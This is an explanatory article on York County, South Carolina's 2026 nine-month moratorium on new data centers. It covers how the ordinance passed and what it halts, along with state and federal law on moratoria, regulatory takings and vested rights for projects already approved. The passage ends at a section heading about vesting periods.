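# York County, South Carolina's nine-month data center moratorium and projects already under construction

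## How York County approves large developments, and why it turned to a pause

York County is on South Carolina's northern border, just south of Charlotte, North Carolina. On July 13, 2026, its county council adopted a nine-month moratorium on new data centers, which runs into April 2027. A moratorium temporarily halts applications or approvals for a kind of development. A council sets it by ordinance, usually to gain time to write new rules.

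The moratorium is a county law, though some headlines called it a South Carolina moratorium. It applies only in York County's unincorporated area, meaning land outside any city or town. The state planning act lets counties plan and zone in their unincorporated areas and lets municipalities do the same within their own limits. A data center inside Rock Hill, Fort Mill, Tega Cay, Clover or York would therefore come under that municipality's rules.

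The South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 5286* (2026) would have barred state and local bodies from giving final approval to permits or incentives for new data centers until January 1, 2028. Twenty-one representatives sponsored it, and the House sent it to the Ways and Means Committee on February 26, the day it was introduced. Blythewood Online's *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums* (2026) reported that there were still no statewide rules in July and that counties were acting one by one. In Spartanburg County, the council took a first vote for a one-year pause four days before hundreds of residents came to a meeting about a $2.8 billion data center already under development there.

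### What neighbors object to

A data center houses computers and the equipment for processing, storing and managing digital data. The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) applies the term to anything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone "hyperscale" facility. The dispute in York County is about large facilities. These use a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, so cooling equipment runs around the clock. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages.

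At a special meeting on February 6, 2026, council members asked how to keep taxpayers from bearing the cost of grid upgrades, according to the Tega Cay Sun's *York County Council Advances New Data Center Regulations in Special Meeting* (2026). They also insisted that data centers should never draw on groundwater wells, although according to that day's presentation, a building with closed-loop or air cooling uses about as much water as three homes. By March, residents were also raising concerns about the health effects of constant industrial noise and light, including heart and sleep disorders, according to the Tega Cay Sun's *York County Council Advances Stricter Data Center Regulations* (2026). At a council meeting on April 6, Nesh Patel, who lives near one site, also objected to nitrogen oxide emissions and complained that no signs warned people buying new homes nearby about what was being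 built.

### The approvals a data center needs

To build a data center in York County, a developer needs a series of approvals from different bodies, and a pause can interrupt that series at several points.

Approval begins with zoning, which divides land into districts and lists the uses each district allows. The county council adopts the zoning map and the written rules. Hubbard explains in *A Guide to South Carolina Zoning Law* that the planning commission, a body of citizen members, studies and recommends them but cannot enact them. A developer who wants to build a data center in a district that does not allow one has to ask the council to rezone the land. Rezoning requires an ordinance, which the council can refuse to pass.

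Where the district does allow the use, the zoning code offers one of three routes:

- A by-right use needs no discretionary decision. If the project meets the written standards, the county has to let it go ahead.
- A conditional use must also meet extra conditions written into the zoning ordinance. This is normally a matter for staff. In the nearby city of Lancaster, for example, the building inspections department checks the conditions and no further review follows, according to Zoneomics' *Conditional Uses and Special Exception Uses*.
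- A special exception requires a public hearing and a decision by the Board of Zoning Appeals, a separate body that also grants variances and hears appeals from staff decisions on zoning.

York County used to allow data centers by right in its two main industrial districts, Light Industrial and Industrial Development. In February 2026 the council began changing the rules to require a special exception instead. Industry representatives objected that this made the outcome subjective. The Board does have more discretion than a staff member with a checklist, but it must still follow the local zoning ordinance. State law lets it grant special exceptions subject to that ordinance's terms and specifies nothing further. Hubbard concludes that the actual tests must be found in the local code. If that code doesn't limit generator hours, for example, the Board has little to hold an applicant to on that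 point.

The developer next submits a site plan, a detailed drawing of buildings, roads and utilities that the county reviews before it issues building permits. State law lets a county assign this review to the planning commission or to designated staff, who have up to sixty days to decide. If they don't act on a complete submission in that time, the law counts the plan as approved, unless the county and the developer have agreed to an extension. A county that wants a pause therefore has good reason to stop accepting site plans altogether. If it accepted a complete plan and held it for nine months without a decision, the developer could argue that the county had approved it by default.

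Any interested party can appeal a staff decision on a land development plan to the planning commission, and then has thirty days to appeal the commission's decision to the circuit court. Decisions of the Board of Zoning Appeals can also be appealed to that court within thirty days.

The developer needs grading approval before moving earth. Under the county code, a project that disturbs an acre or more must have a full stormwater plan. The code's *Comprehensive Stormwater Pollution Prevention Plan Requirements*, hosted by American Legal Publishing, require the plan to include the present and proposed shape of the land, a work schedule, and calculations of how ponds and channels would handle a storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The county's Planning and Development Department approves the plan by stamping, signing and dating it, without a board vote or hearing. The approval lasts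 five years and means only that the plan meets the stormwater rules.

The building permit comes next. York County's code defines it as written permission from a building official to construct or renovate a building at a specific location. Because each permit covers a building rather than the whole project, a campus can hold finished buildings, half-built ones and others that nobody has yet applied to build. County inspectors check the work stage by stage up to final approval. The last document is usually a certificate of occupancy, which allows people to begin using the building. Jasper County, elsewhere in the state, has a code, reproduced in Zoneomics' *Definitions*, that describes the certificate as certifying that a structure complies with both the zoning ordinance and the building code.

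These approvals do not substitute for one another. The county's permit portal, *Online Permitting and Plan Review for Planning & Development Services*, lists site construction plans, commercial building plans and zoning requests as separate kinds of submission. At the April 6 meeting, one speaker complained that the county had let another facility operate without ever producing a zoning compliance decision, according to WRHI's *York County Council Honors Late County Attorney* (2026). She said the civil construction approval on file expressly states that it is not a zoning document. Her argument was about what the law requires, and no court had settled it. The dispute shows that a site can be well into construction while people still disagree about whether one of the earlier approvals exists.

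### How an ordinance passes

A moratorium suspends procedures set by county law, so the council needs an ordinance to impose one. South Carolina law requires a county council to read an ordinance at three public meetings on separate days. Under York County's code, as published by American Legal Publishing, the council doesn't have to read the ordinance aloud if every member has a copy, unless a member asks. A reading counts when a majority of the members present vote for the ordinance.

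At first reading, the council can normally debate and amend the proposal, and the chair may send it to a committee. Members must receive the complete text at least a day before second reading, when they can amend it again. Third reading must come at least seven days after the second, and members can still make changes then. If the ordinance requires a public hearing, the council must hold it before taking final action. The ordinance becomes law when it passes third reading.

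The council has two faster options, but neither suited a nine-month pause. It can adopt a resolution at a single meeting, but a resolution only expresses an opinion or recommendation and has no legal force. It can also pass an emergency ordinance, which takes effect immediately if two-thirds of the members present vote for it. An emergency ordinance must deal with a public emergency affecting life, health, safety or property, and it expires on the sixty-first day.

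The ordinary route gave anyone planning a data center four weeks' notice that a halt was probably coming. The moratorium had its first reading on June 15, its second on June 29 and its third on July 13. Govly's *York County Transportation Committee Meeting & York County Council Meeting* (2026) records the third reading.

### The request for nine months

The pause grew out of tighter standards that the council had taken up in February but had not finished. The standards passed second reading on March 16 by five votes to two. Instead of going straight to a third vote, they went back to the council's Planning and Zoning Committee, which is made up of council members and is separate from the planning commission. They needed more study on how to decommission disused data centers and whether to allow on-site power generation.

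On May 6 the committee asked for research on a longer list of items. The interim county attorney, Laura Dover, reported back on May 26, in a meeting that WRHI's *York County Planning & Zoning Committee Recommends 9-Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes. She answered some items quickly. For instance, the committee had asked about compliance with state law, and she said every county ordinance has to comply with it anyway.

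Four questions remained open. One concerned rate-making, the process that sets electricity prices, and the fear that households will pay for equipment a utility installs to serve a data center. Another was whether data centers should be able to generate their own power. The committee also wanted to look at noise studies separate from the existing nuisance ordinance, and at limits on generator use.

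The draft standards already covered noise, vibration and heat. Dover advised that if the committee wanted to refine them, the county should hire a subject-matter expert to examine how other jurisdictions had handled the same problems and how to fit their solutions into a zoning ordinance. The committee's chair, Debi Cloninger, said the work would need more time, and her colleague Tommy Adkins agreed. The committee then voted without opposition to recommend that the council adopt a nine-month moratorium to allow time to complete the research.

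The council had already decided in February to apply its draft standards to new applications, but the county probably still needed a pause because the Board of Zoning Appeals has limited powers. Without the pause, an application filed in the summer of 2026 would have gone to the Board under standards that the committee itself considered incomplete, and the Board could not have added the missing ones. A developer who won approval under those standards might have kept it regardless of what the experts later recommended. The pause prevents this, but it also delays any project that would have met the stricter rules.

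When the ordinance came up for first reading on June 15, the interim county attorney named four subjects for study, according to WRHI's *York County Council Approves Data Center Moratorium First Reading* (2026): electricity rates, generators, noise and the effect of heat on neighboring properties. Heat was new to the list, and on-site power generation was no longer on it.

Much of the public comment that evening concerned a campus that QTS, a data center company, was already building near Lake Wylie. Only a few of its nine planned buildings were under construction. Julie Ferrell, a resident, asked the council to make sure the pause covered the five buildings that, by her count, had not yet entered the permit process. Councilman William "Bump" Roddey said that people who call for a moratorium expect it to shut down what the county has already approved. He doubted that it would and asked whether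 he was right. Dover replied that this was "a difficult question to answer with specificity" and that the county was seeking legal advice, WSOC-TV reported.

The next day a county spokesperson told the station that the moratorium would apply to every project except those with vested rights, meaning a legal right to finish a development under the rules in force when the county approved its plan. This suggested that the buildings already under construction at the QTS site would be protected, but left open whether approval of the campus could also protect planned buildings that had no permits of their own.

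## What the ordinance stops and how the council adopted it

Hyslip (2026), in *York County Council approves nine month data center moratorium*, reported that the ordinance bars the county from accepting site plans for new data centers. The county also cannot grant these projects a conditional use permit, a special exception or any other approval for land use or development. During the moratorium, county staff are to study how data centers affect water, power and neighboring property.

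### The approvals on hold

The list covers several routes to approval, which matters because the council had not finished changing data centers from a by-right use to one that needs a special exception. If a developer could show that the old rules still governed an application, a halt on special exceptions alone would not have stopped the project. The halt on site plans does, because even a by-right project needs a site plan. The ordinance also blocks the special exceptions that the draft rules would require. Conditional use approvals seem to be on the list as a precaution, because neither version of the rules relied on them for data centers in the main industrial districts.

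According to WRHI's *York County Council Passes Second Reading of $1.5 Billion Biopharma Deal*, the ordinance halts the "consideration or issuance" of these approvals. Because the halt covers consideration, the Board cannot hold hearings during the pause to have approvals ready when it ends.

The catch-all phrase at the end of the list is harder to interpret. WRHI's accounts of the first two votes mention neither building permits nor grading approvals, though either could count as a "development approval" in ordinary language. The ambiguity hardly matters for a new project, because the developer cannot get a building permit without a site plan. It matters much more for a developer who has an approved site plan but still needs permits for individual buildings, so it is relevant to the QTS campus.

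### The land and facilities it covers

The pause applies only where county zoning applies. When a city annexes a property, the city's zoning replaces the county's, so a developer could try to avoid the pause by asking a city to annex a site. Jonathan Buono, the county's planning and development director, told the council's Planning and Zoning Committee in May that a utility services boundary at Antioch Church effectively limits how far Rock Hill can annex to the west and north, WRHI reported. He was discussing a plan for the Newport area, and he noted that the boundary could be adjusted.

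The definition of a data center determines how small a facility the moratorium covers, and WRHI's reports of the first two votes do not include one. A definition as broad as Charlotte's could delay an ordinary office or hospital. Residents and council members talked about large facilities, and nothing in the reported debate suggests that the council wanted to delay offices or hospitals.

At the council's June 1 meeting, some residents complained that outdated zoning had let huge computing warehouses avoid scrutiny behind code names and words such as "campuses," according to WRHI's *York County Cuts Tax Rate, Faces Data Center Backlash* (2026). Renaming a project probably wouldn't exempt it from the pause. Buono confirmed in May that the county code does not permit a use that it does not define, so a developer who argued that a computing facility was not a data center would have to show that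 it fit another use on the county's list.

It is less clear whether the pause covers expansions of existing data centers. Hyslip describes a halt on approvals for "new data centers," so an owner might argue that an extra building is only an addition to an existing one. WRHI's report of the June 15 meeting describes a halt on new approvals for data centers, which would cover the addition. Summaries of the June 29 and June 30 meetings also refer simply to approvals for data centers, so the broader reading is probably closer to the ordinance's wording.

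The moratorium does not apply to projects with vested rights. At first reading, county attorneys said they would draft the ordinance to comply with South Carolina's vested rights law. These projects would be protected even if the ordinance did not mention them, because a county ordinance cannot take away a right that state law grants.

### Nine months, with an option to extend

The ordinance took effect as soon as the council adopted it on July 13. Nine months from that day is April 13, 2027. The council also directed staff to hold in abeyance any data center application pending on the effective date, keeping it on file without approving or refusing it. This removed most of the advantage of rushing in an application after the first vote, because any application the county had not approved by July 13 went on hold.

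The council can extend the pause by resolution if the county determines that it needs more time for its studies. A resolution needs only one vote, whereas adopting the moratorium took three votes over four weeks, a recommendation from the planning commission and a public hearing. Since a resolution has no legal force of its own, the power to extend has to come from the ordinance. A landowner facing a long extension could argue that it required another ordinance.

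WSOC-TV's *York County hoping to put out bids for data center study* (2026), citing the Rock Hill Herald, reported on October 5 that the county hoped to invite bids for the study that month. The Herald said the county would probably extend the moratorium, partly because experts might be hard to find. Almost three of the nine months had passed by then. The consultants will need time to do the study, and the council will then need time to turn their findings into zoning rules.

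### The dispute at first reading

On June 1, before the committee's proposal reached the council's agenda, residents of York and Rock Hill urged the council to adopt it and to study the effects of noise, water use and electricity demand on nearby farmland. A standing-room crowd attended the council's first vote on June 15.

Councilman William "Bump" Roddey said he did not have enough information about whether the pause would apply to the existing QTS project. He moved to get legal advice in executive session, which is closed to the public, before the vote. No one seconded the motion, so it failed. Roddey then abstained, and the ordinance passed its first reading.

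Roddey argued that members were voting on something they could not explain to the public. He had a point, since the interim county attorney, Laura Dover, could not yet answer his question about QTS. The ordinance may also have been unfinished, since county attorneys were still describing how they would draft it. Council rules allow a vote on an unfinished ordinance at first reading.

He also said that the ordinance on the agenda differed from what the council had originally referred to the committee. The committee's May 26 meeting supports his account, since members were working on the draft standards when they voted to recommend a moratorium. That was a reasonable response to unfinished research.

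A closed session might have helped members decide how to vote, but it would not by itself have given residents an explanation. Waiting for a complete legal opinion would have delayed the halt on approvals, which could not begin until third reading. Passing first reading committed the council to very little, since members still had two votes in which to amend or reject the ordinance and four weeks to get advice.

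### Second and third readings

The council took its second vote on June 29, at a special meeting called to deal with the moratorium and a tax agreement for a pharmaceutical company. The moratorium passed 7-0, with Roddey voting for it this time. The county had told WSOC-TV that it would provide more details about how the pause would apply before this vote, but WRHI's report of the meeting does not mention any.

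The moratorium, meant to give the county time to improve its data center standards, won more support than the standards themselves. Roddey and Andy Litten had voted against the standards in March, according to the Tega Cay Sun. Both voted for the moratorium on June 29, and Litten also belonged to the committee that recommended it. The standards would settle what a developer had to do, while the moratorium postponed that decision. Members could therefore support a pause whether they thought the draft was too strict or left too much out.

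The planning commission considered the moratorium on June 30, the day after the council's second vote. Govly's *York County Planning & Commission Meeting* (2026) records that the commission unanimously recommended approval. Commissioners discussed hiring independent experts and whether the county could legally regulate the effects of data centers through local ordinances. They also considered their economic benefits and how the county might amend its rules after the study.

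The county's legal authority limits what the pause can achieve. The county can restrict generator use or noise through its zoning code, but a state commission approves the rates that investor-owned electric utilities charge. Even if a study found that data centers raise household bills, the county would have few ways to prevent it. The case for pausing first is therefore stronger for noise, heat and generators, where the county can turn a consultant's findings into conditions for approval.

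The council held its public hearing on July 13. Residents spoke for about an hour, and Govly notes extensive concern about noise, pollution and health. The ordinance then passed third reading 6-0. Roddey, who had pressed hardest for a legal answer, abstained on the first vote, supported the ordinance on the second and was absent for the third.

The main terms appear to have stayed the same through all three votes. Reports of each vote describe a nine-month halt in the unincorporated area, covering site plans, special exceptions, conditional uses and other land use approvals. WRHI first mentioned the option to extend the moratorium at second reading and the order to hold pending applications after third reading. The council may have added these provisions later, or they may have been in the original draft. WRHI's reports of the first two votes mention no amendments.

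By the end of June, the planning commission was discussing a study that went beyond the four subjects Dover had named at first reading to cover the energy grid, water use, environmental factors and the value of adjacent property. Water had been among residents' main concerns on June 1, so the broader study addresses their concerns more fully. It also requires more kinds of expertise, which may be one reason the county expected trouble finding people to do the study.

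### What the pause leaves alone

At first reading, Councilman A. Watts Huckabee Sr. argued that the county should write capacity standards for any industry that uses a lot of resources. Otherwise, he said, the county would be in a similar position when the next large user of energy or water arrived. His proposal addresses a gap in the moratorium, which would not delay a factory that used as much electricity as a data center and put the same load on the grid.

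But capacity standards would take time to write, and they would also apply to manufacturers the county is trying to attract. They would not address every objection to data centers, because a facility can stay within a power limit and still keep its neighbors awake. Huckabee's idea was compatible with a pause, and he voted for the moratorium at second and third reading.

On the night of the second reading, the council also advanced the tax agreement for the pharmaceutical company, which Govly's *York County Special Call Meeting* (2026) identifies as Octapharma. The company plans to invest $1.5 billion in a headquarters and factory in Rock Hill. The moratorium is too narrow to affect the project, which is not a data center and is also inside a city.

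The pause also does not affect Silfab, a solar manufacturer whose plant in a light industrial zone near Fort Mill has drawn complaints at the same council meetings. On June 15, Amanda Lane told members that she had sold her home and taken her daughter out of school after a series of chemical incidents at the plant. Huckabee's capacity standards might not have helped her either, because her complaint was about chemicals, not water or power use.

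On the evening it recommended the moratorium, the Planning and Zoning Committee also sent the planning commission an amendment that would allow more uses, including building supply stores and vehicle repair shops, in one of the industrial districts where data centers had been allowed by right.

The ordinance stops the county from granting new permission for data centers but does not withdraw permission the county has already given, so a data center that has its approvals can keep operating. Cities and towns in the county can still approve data centers.

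Developers can also prepare for the end of the pause by buying land, commissioning designs and negotiating with utilities, none of which requires a land use approval from the county. The reported terms do not rule out a new tax agreement with a data center company, since that is a financial contract and does not authorize construction. The statewide bill introduced in February would also have blocked such incentives.

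## The legal limits on a county's power to pause development

A South Carolina council needs an ordinance to halt development. This rule comes from *Simpkins v. City of Gaffney* (1993), a state Court of Appeals case about a single duplex.

### The Gaffney duplex

Tessa Simpkins owned two adjoining lots in Gaffney, a city west of York County, one with a house and the other empty. She wanted to build three duplexes, which the zoning allowed, but in 1989 she could get financing for only two. The city issued a permit for those in May, and she finished them in September.

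By then a group of citizens had asked the city to rezone the area for single-family houses, and the planning commission had split 2-2 on the request. On October 10 the city council unanimously passed a motion that barred zoning changes until the city finished a land-use survey. The motion also halted building permits for duplexes and apartment buildings citywide. The survey had no completion date. When Simpkins applied in December to build her third duplex, the city refused.

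The South Carolina Court of Appeals upheld an order requiring the city to issue the permit, for two reasons. State law let cities amend, change or repeal their zoning ordinances, but no statute let them suspend one. A council also could not suspend an ordinance by passing a motion, because it needed another ordinance or something of equal legal rank.

Gaffney also had to pay Simpkins's attorney fees because the court found that the city had clearly acted without substantial justification. The city had relied on an earlier decision, *Stratos v. Town of Ravenel*, which it read as allowing any moratorium that was uniform and reasonably short. But the judges pointed out that nobody in that appeal had challenged the town's right to impose a moratorium.

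York County's council adopted its pause as an ordinance, so it avoided the mistake of acting by motion. The court's other reason is harder to set aside, because an ordinance doesn't help if a council has no power to suspend its zoning. The judges cited a Virginia decision that described a moratorium ordinance as void because no statute authorized it. That ordinance, like York County's, stopped developers from filing site plans while officials prepared new zoning rules.

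In an earlier dispute between York County and the state's Department of Health and Environmental Control, an administrative law court found that the county council lacked authority to enact a moratorium ordinance. The case cites *Simpkins v. City of Gaffney*. Administrative law courts review the decisions of state agencies, and their findings do not bind the courts that would hear a challenge to the data center pause.

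The Municipal Association of South Carolina, which advises the state's cities and towns, reads the Gaffney decision more narrowly. It holds that a council may impose a moratorium if it does so by ordinance, because the moratorium then acts as a temporary zoning change. Later legislation makes this the better reading. The court was interpreting older statutes about cities, and counties now zone under the *South Carolina Local Government Comprehensive Planning Enabling Act of 1994*. Two years later, the legislature set rules for adopting moratorium ordinances, which would have made little sense if councils had no power to adopt them.

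### The 1996 notice law

Those rules are in section 6-1-110 of the state code, which the South Carolina General Assembly added in *An Act to Amend the Code of Laws of South Carolina, 1976* (1996). The section has only two sentences. The first requires a county to give two weeks' notice in a newspaper of general circulation in the county where the project is located before adopting a moratorium on "a construction project for which a permit has been granted." The second requires "at least two readings which are a week apart" for every moratorium. Counsel Stack's *South Carolina § 6-1-110* shows the same wording today.

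York County easily met the requirement for readings, since its council held three, each two weeks after the one before.

It is less certain whether the county met the notice requirement. Neither WRHI nor Hyslip mentions a newspaper notice, though the county had time to publish one by June 29, two weeks before the final vote. Section 6-1-110 does not specify what the notice must contain, so a newspaper advertisement for the July 13 public hearing might have been enough. An announcement on the county's website would probably not have been. The state attorney general concluded in 2015 that even online newspapers do not qualify under laws of this kind, according to the South Carolina Legislature's *General Provisions*, an annotated edition of the code.

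If no notice appeared, the pause would still apply to a developer who has no permit, because the notice requirement protects only permitted projects. The omission would matter if the county tried to use the ordinance to stop a permitted project. The meaning of "project," which the section does not define, could then matter a great deal. On a campus where each building needs its own permit, a developer could argue that the campus is one project and that the first permit entitled all of it to notice. The county could reply that each building is a separate project.

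The law's wording suggests that a county that gives notice may stop a project that already has a permit, since a ban on acting without notice implies that acting with notice is lawful. The legislature also had such projects specifically in mind.

The section is weak support for a power as drastic as halting development. It sets no maximum length for the halt and does not address the money a developer may already have spent. It is also written as a restriction on counties, so a council that complies with it could still violate another law. The annotated code lists no court decisions interpreting the section.

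South Carolina's Vested Rights Act of 2004 limits the power further. When two statutes overlap, courts usually try to give effect to both, which is possible here. A county must give notice to pause a permitted project, and even then it cannot override a vested right. Section 6-1-110 would still matter to a developer who has a permit but never gained a vested right or has lost it.

### Six months as a rule of thumb

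South Carolina's courts have never set out criteria for a valid moratorium. The Municipal Association of South Carolina therefore looks to a leading Minnesota case, under which the government must be researching and making changes to its zoning ordinance or comprehensive plan, must limit the moratorium's duration, and must act promptly. The association advises cities and towns, but the same reasoning applies to a county that suspends its own zoning.

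York County has a good case that its moratorium serves a valid purpose, since the council adopted it to allow time for research. A challenger might object that the county has little control over electricity rates, one of the research topics, but that would not weaken the case for studying noise, heat and generators.

The association reports a consensus among practitioners that a six-month pause is presumptively reasonable. Some ordinances let the council extend the pause once, by resolution, for up to three more months. York County began with nine months, as long as a six-month pause with the full extension. WRHI's account of the ordinance mentions no limit on the number or length of extensions. Even a three-month extension would bring the total to a year, twice the presumptively reasonable period.

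Six months is a rule of thumb, however, and the association accepts that a court might uphold a longer pause. York County can argue that a study of generators, heat and noise takes longer than an ordinary zoning revision, but that argument depends on the county doing the study. The association warns that a court would probably view unfavorably a government that "simply sat on its hands" during a moratorium, and in early October York County had not yet invited bids for its study.

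The plan to extend the moratorium by resolution carries a separate risk. A landowner could cite the Gaffney decision to argue that an extension requires another ordinance. Under the 1996 law, a single vote would also be insufficient if an extension counts as imposing a moratorium, which requires two readings a week apart. Passing the extension as a new ordinance would be safer. If that took as long as the first ordinance, the council would need to hold first reading by March 16, 2027, to finish by April 13.

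The association also thinks state law probably does not require the same public notice and hearing for a moratorium as for a zoning amendment, but no South Carolina court has decided the question. York County held a hearing and sent the ordinance to its planning commission, which makes the moratorium harder to challenge on this ground.

### When a delay becomes a taking

A moratorium can satisfy all these rules and still cost the county money. The U.S. and South Carolina constitutions require the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A restriction on land use can be severe enough to have the same effect, which is called a regulatory taking. If a court finds one, the government owes compensation for the time the restriction was in force, even if the restriction has since been lifted.

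In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government generally has to pay the owner when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land. The landowner in that case had paid $975,000 for two coastal lots before a new state law made them worthless. When a regulation leaves land with some economically beneficial use, courts apply a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

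Landowners at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, tried to have the stricter rule applied to a temporary ban. A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land while it wrote a plan to protect the lake's water. Its two successive moratoria lasted 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984. About 400 owners of vacant lots, most of whom had hoped to build a single-family home, sued alongside an association of some 2,000 owners. They argued that the agency had taken all use of their land for 32 months and should pay them for it.

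In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the landowners lost six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that ownership extends over time as well as space. Owners can still use their land after a temporary ban, and the land recovers its value when the ban ends. If courts looked only at the months of the ban, any delay, even the wait for an ordinary building permit, would count as a total loss. Stevens also worried that governments that had to pay for every pause might rush their plans or stop using moratoria, and that landowners would hurry to build before new rules arrived.

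The Court left open the possibility that a 32-month moratorium could require compensation. The owners had argued only that the ban was automatically a taking, and had not appealed a lower court's finding that they lost under the balancing test. Stevens acknowledged that they might have had a claim under that test. He also wrote that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism," but declined to make one year a cutoff. He thought state legislatures were better placed to set limits. The opinion lists several states that had done so, with limits ranging from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan, but South Carolina is not among them.

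In *Byrd v. City of Hartsville* (2005), the South Carolina Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a shorter delay. Phelix Byrd owned farmland that was part of a National Historic Landmark. He had a buyer for a small parcel if the city rezoned it for commercial use. The city feared that the whole area would lose its landmark status if the parcel were developed, so it delayed the decision for eleven months. By the time it approved the rezoning, the buyer had lost his financing, and the sale fell through. Byrd later asked the city to rezone the rest of his land within city limits, and it did so in less than two months.

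Byrd sued over both delays and lost. The court considered the length of the delays, the city's reasons and the economic effect on Byrd in deciding whether either delay "ever became unreasonable." Protecting the landmark was a legitimate reason to wait, and Byrd could keep farming. The court measured the harm against all of his land in the city, and the lost sale involved only a small part of it.

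The court rejected the City of Hartsville's argument that a temporary restriction can never be a taking if the owner still has some use of the land. York County therefore cannot defeat a takings claim simply by showing that a data center site could hold a warehouse instead, because a court would still have to weigh the harm.

Chief Justice Jean Toal dissented, arguing that eleven months was more than enough time for the city to find out whether rezoning threatened the landmark. She would have ordered the city to pay. The majority replied that she had considered the length of the delay but not its economic effect. The South Carolina Supreme Court rejected another landowner's claim in *The Gulfstream Café v. Georgetown County* (2025), and the legal research service Casemine reports that it again used the balancing test.

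### Nine months and beyond

These decisions make a takings claim over York County's first nine months unlikely to succeed. The pause is shorter than Byrd's eleven-month wait, and it stops only one kind of development. Even Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in the Lake Tahoe case, distinguished that ban from typical moratoria, which cover particular categories such as fast-food restaurants. The majority also cited a similar case from Colorado, where the state's court of appeals found no compensable taking after a city halted development in its gambling district for ten months while it studied how much growth it could absorb.

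Some developers would have a stronger case than Byrd did. He needed a rezoning that the city was free to refuse, whereas York County used to allow data centers by right in its main industrial districts. A company that paid a premium for industrial land on that basis could point to a specific expectation and a measurable loss. In the Lake Tahoe case, however, the trial court counted it against the owners that almost everyone there knew restrictions were coming. York County's council began tightening its rules in February 2026, so a company that bought land after that would have trouble arguing that it didn't expect restrictions.

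The harm would also be greater for a company with half-finished buildings. Byrd's farm kept operating while he waited, but a stalled construction site earns nothing, and the company's lenders still expect payment. This gives the county a financial reason, apart from the Vested Rights Act, to be careful about applying the pause to work already under way.

Extending the moratorium would weaken the county's position, though not at any fixed point. Three more months would take the pause past Byrd's eleven months and up to the one-year mark Stevens mentioned. A court would then ask why the county needed the time. Trouble finding experts is a legitimate reason if the county looked for them promptly. The Lake Tahoe agency missed its deadlines too, and the courts accepted that its task was complicated and that it was acting in good faith. A county that spent months without starting its study would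 be in a worse position and would find it harder to answer Toal's question about how long an investigation should take.

Repeated extensions carry a legal risk because the U.S. Supreme Court has not decided whether courts should treat a series of "rolling" moratoria as a single long ban. The Lake Tahoe owners made that argument, but the Court did not agree to hear it. The trial judge had noticed that neither of the agency's moratoria had a fixed end date in practice. One lasted until the agency finished its plan, and the agency renewed the other after its initial 90 days. York County's pause has an end date, but each extension would make that date less convincing. The county could reduce the risk by tying any extension to a specific unfinished task, such as a consultant's noise report, and ending the pause once the council has acted on it.

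## How South Carolina law protects projects already approved

A landowner who wins a takings case receives money but not permission to build, and a developer with an approved plan usually wants to finish the project. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Vested Rights Act* (2004) protects the developer's right to do so. Legislators wanted to protect the expectations of landowners who spend heavily on site studies, engineers and consultants to win approval under existing rules. A 1993 law already protected developers who had signed a development agreement with a local government, but others had no comparable statute.

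The Act took effect on July 1, 2005. It sets minimum terms and leaves some choices to counties and cities. York County adopted its own version on June 6, 2005, and amended it in 2019. Where the Act offers a choice, the county generally took the option that protects developers less.

### What counts as an approved plan

A vested right begins when the county approves a site specific development plan. The plan must describe "with reasonable certainty" the types of use on a property and their density or intensity. For a data center, a drawing that fixes the number, size and position of the buildings would probably qualify, while a brochure map would not. Under the Act, the plan can take the form of a subdivision plat (a map dividing land into lots), a general development plan, a variance, a conditional use permit plan or any similar approval the county uses.

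The approval must also be final. Under the county code, as published by American Legal Publishing, a developer has no vested right until it has paid all fees, obtained all required approvals and won any administrative appeal. A neighbor can therefore delay the right by appealing a site plan to the planning commission. If the appeal were still pending when a moratorium began, the developer would have no vested right under the county's rules.

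The Act lets each county decide whether to grant a vested right to a plan approved with conditions, and York County does not. A developer there receives the right only after the planning commission approves the plan without conditions and expressly grants the right in writing.

State law also limits how late a county can set the vesting date. A vested right must begin before the county issues a building permit, and no later than the approval that lets the developer start spending on grading, utilities and streets. York County's *Conditions and Limitations* sets the date at the planning commission's approval of the site plan. The same section forbids developers from starting that work before the approval and denies them a vested right if they do.

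State law allows staff to approve a site plan, but the county code recognizes only the planning commission's approval, so the county could argue that a plan approved by staff never vested. The developer would have the better argument. The Act defines "local governing body" to include any county body authorized to make land-use decisions, and its deadline for vesting depends on when the developer may begin work. If a staff approval lets grading begin, the county can hardly postpone the vested right until a commission vote that may never take place.

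Courts may first interpret York County's vesting rules in a separate dispute over the Silfab solar plant. Cox (2026), who chairs the county council, wrote in an April letter to the state attorney general that several pending lawsuits concerned issues he had raised about the plant. His questions covered zoning, vested rights and permits.

### Why a moratorium cannot delay a vested plan

Under the Act's central rule, section 6-29-1540(13), a change in zoning or land-use regulations after a plan has vested does not "affect, prevent, or delay" the plan's development unless the landowner consents. York County's code has almost identical wording.

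A moratorium fits this rule closely because its purpose is to delay development. After the Gaffney decision, the best legal basis for a moratorium is that it acts as a temporary zoning change, and a moratorium that is valid on that basis also comes under section 1540(13). The county might argue that its moratorium only suspends procedures and doesn't change any land-use regulation, but that would mean giving up this legal basis.

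The rule also resolves much of the uncertainty about whether York County's moratorium covers building permits. If a developer has a vested site plan but no permit for one of its buildings, refusing to process the permit because of the moratorium would delay development under a vested plan. The county can still reject an application that fails the building code, but it cannot put other applications under the plan aside until April.

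The county could also argue that the moratorium protects "public health, safety, and welfare," since the council adopted it partly because residents feared noise and pollution. Vested plans remain subject to later laws that serve that purpose. The Act's examples are building, fire, plumbing, electrical and mechanical codes. It also lists rules on nonconforming uses (uses that were lawful when they began but no longer meet the zoning), if those rules make no allowance for vested rights.

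The list is not exhaustive, so a court could add to it, but it probably would not add a moratorium. Under the state planning act, as published by the South Carolina Legislature, one purpose of all zoning is to promote public health, safety and general welfare. If that purpose were enough to override a vested right, section 1540(13) would protect almost nobody. A court could more plausibly add a countywide limit on generator exhaust or nighttime noise, since a developer could comply with it and still build the approved project.

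The vested right belongs to the land, so a buyer acquires it with the property. A county may not require a developer to waive this right as a condition of approving a plan. York County could therefore ask a company to delay a vested building during the study, but the company could refuse.

### Two years, with annual extensions

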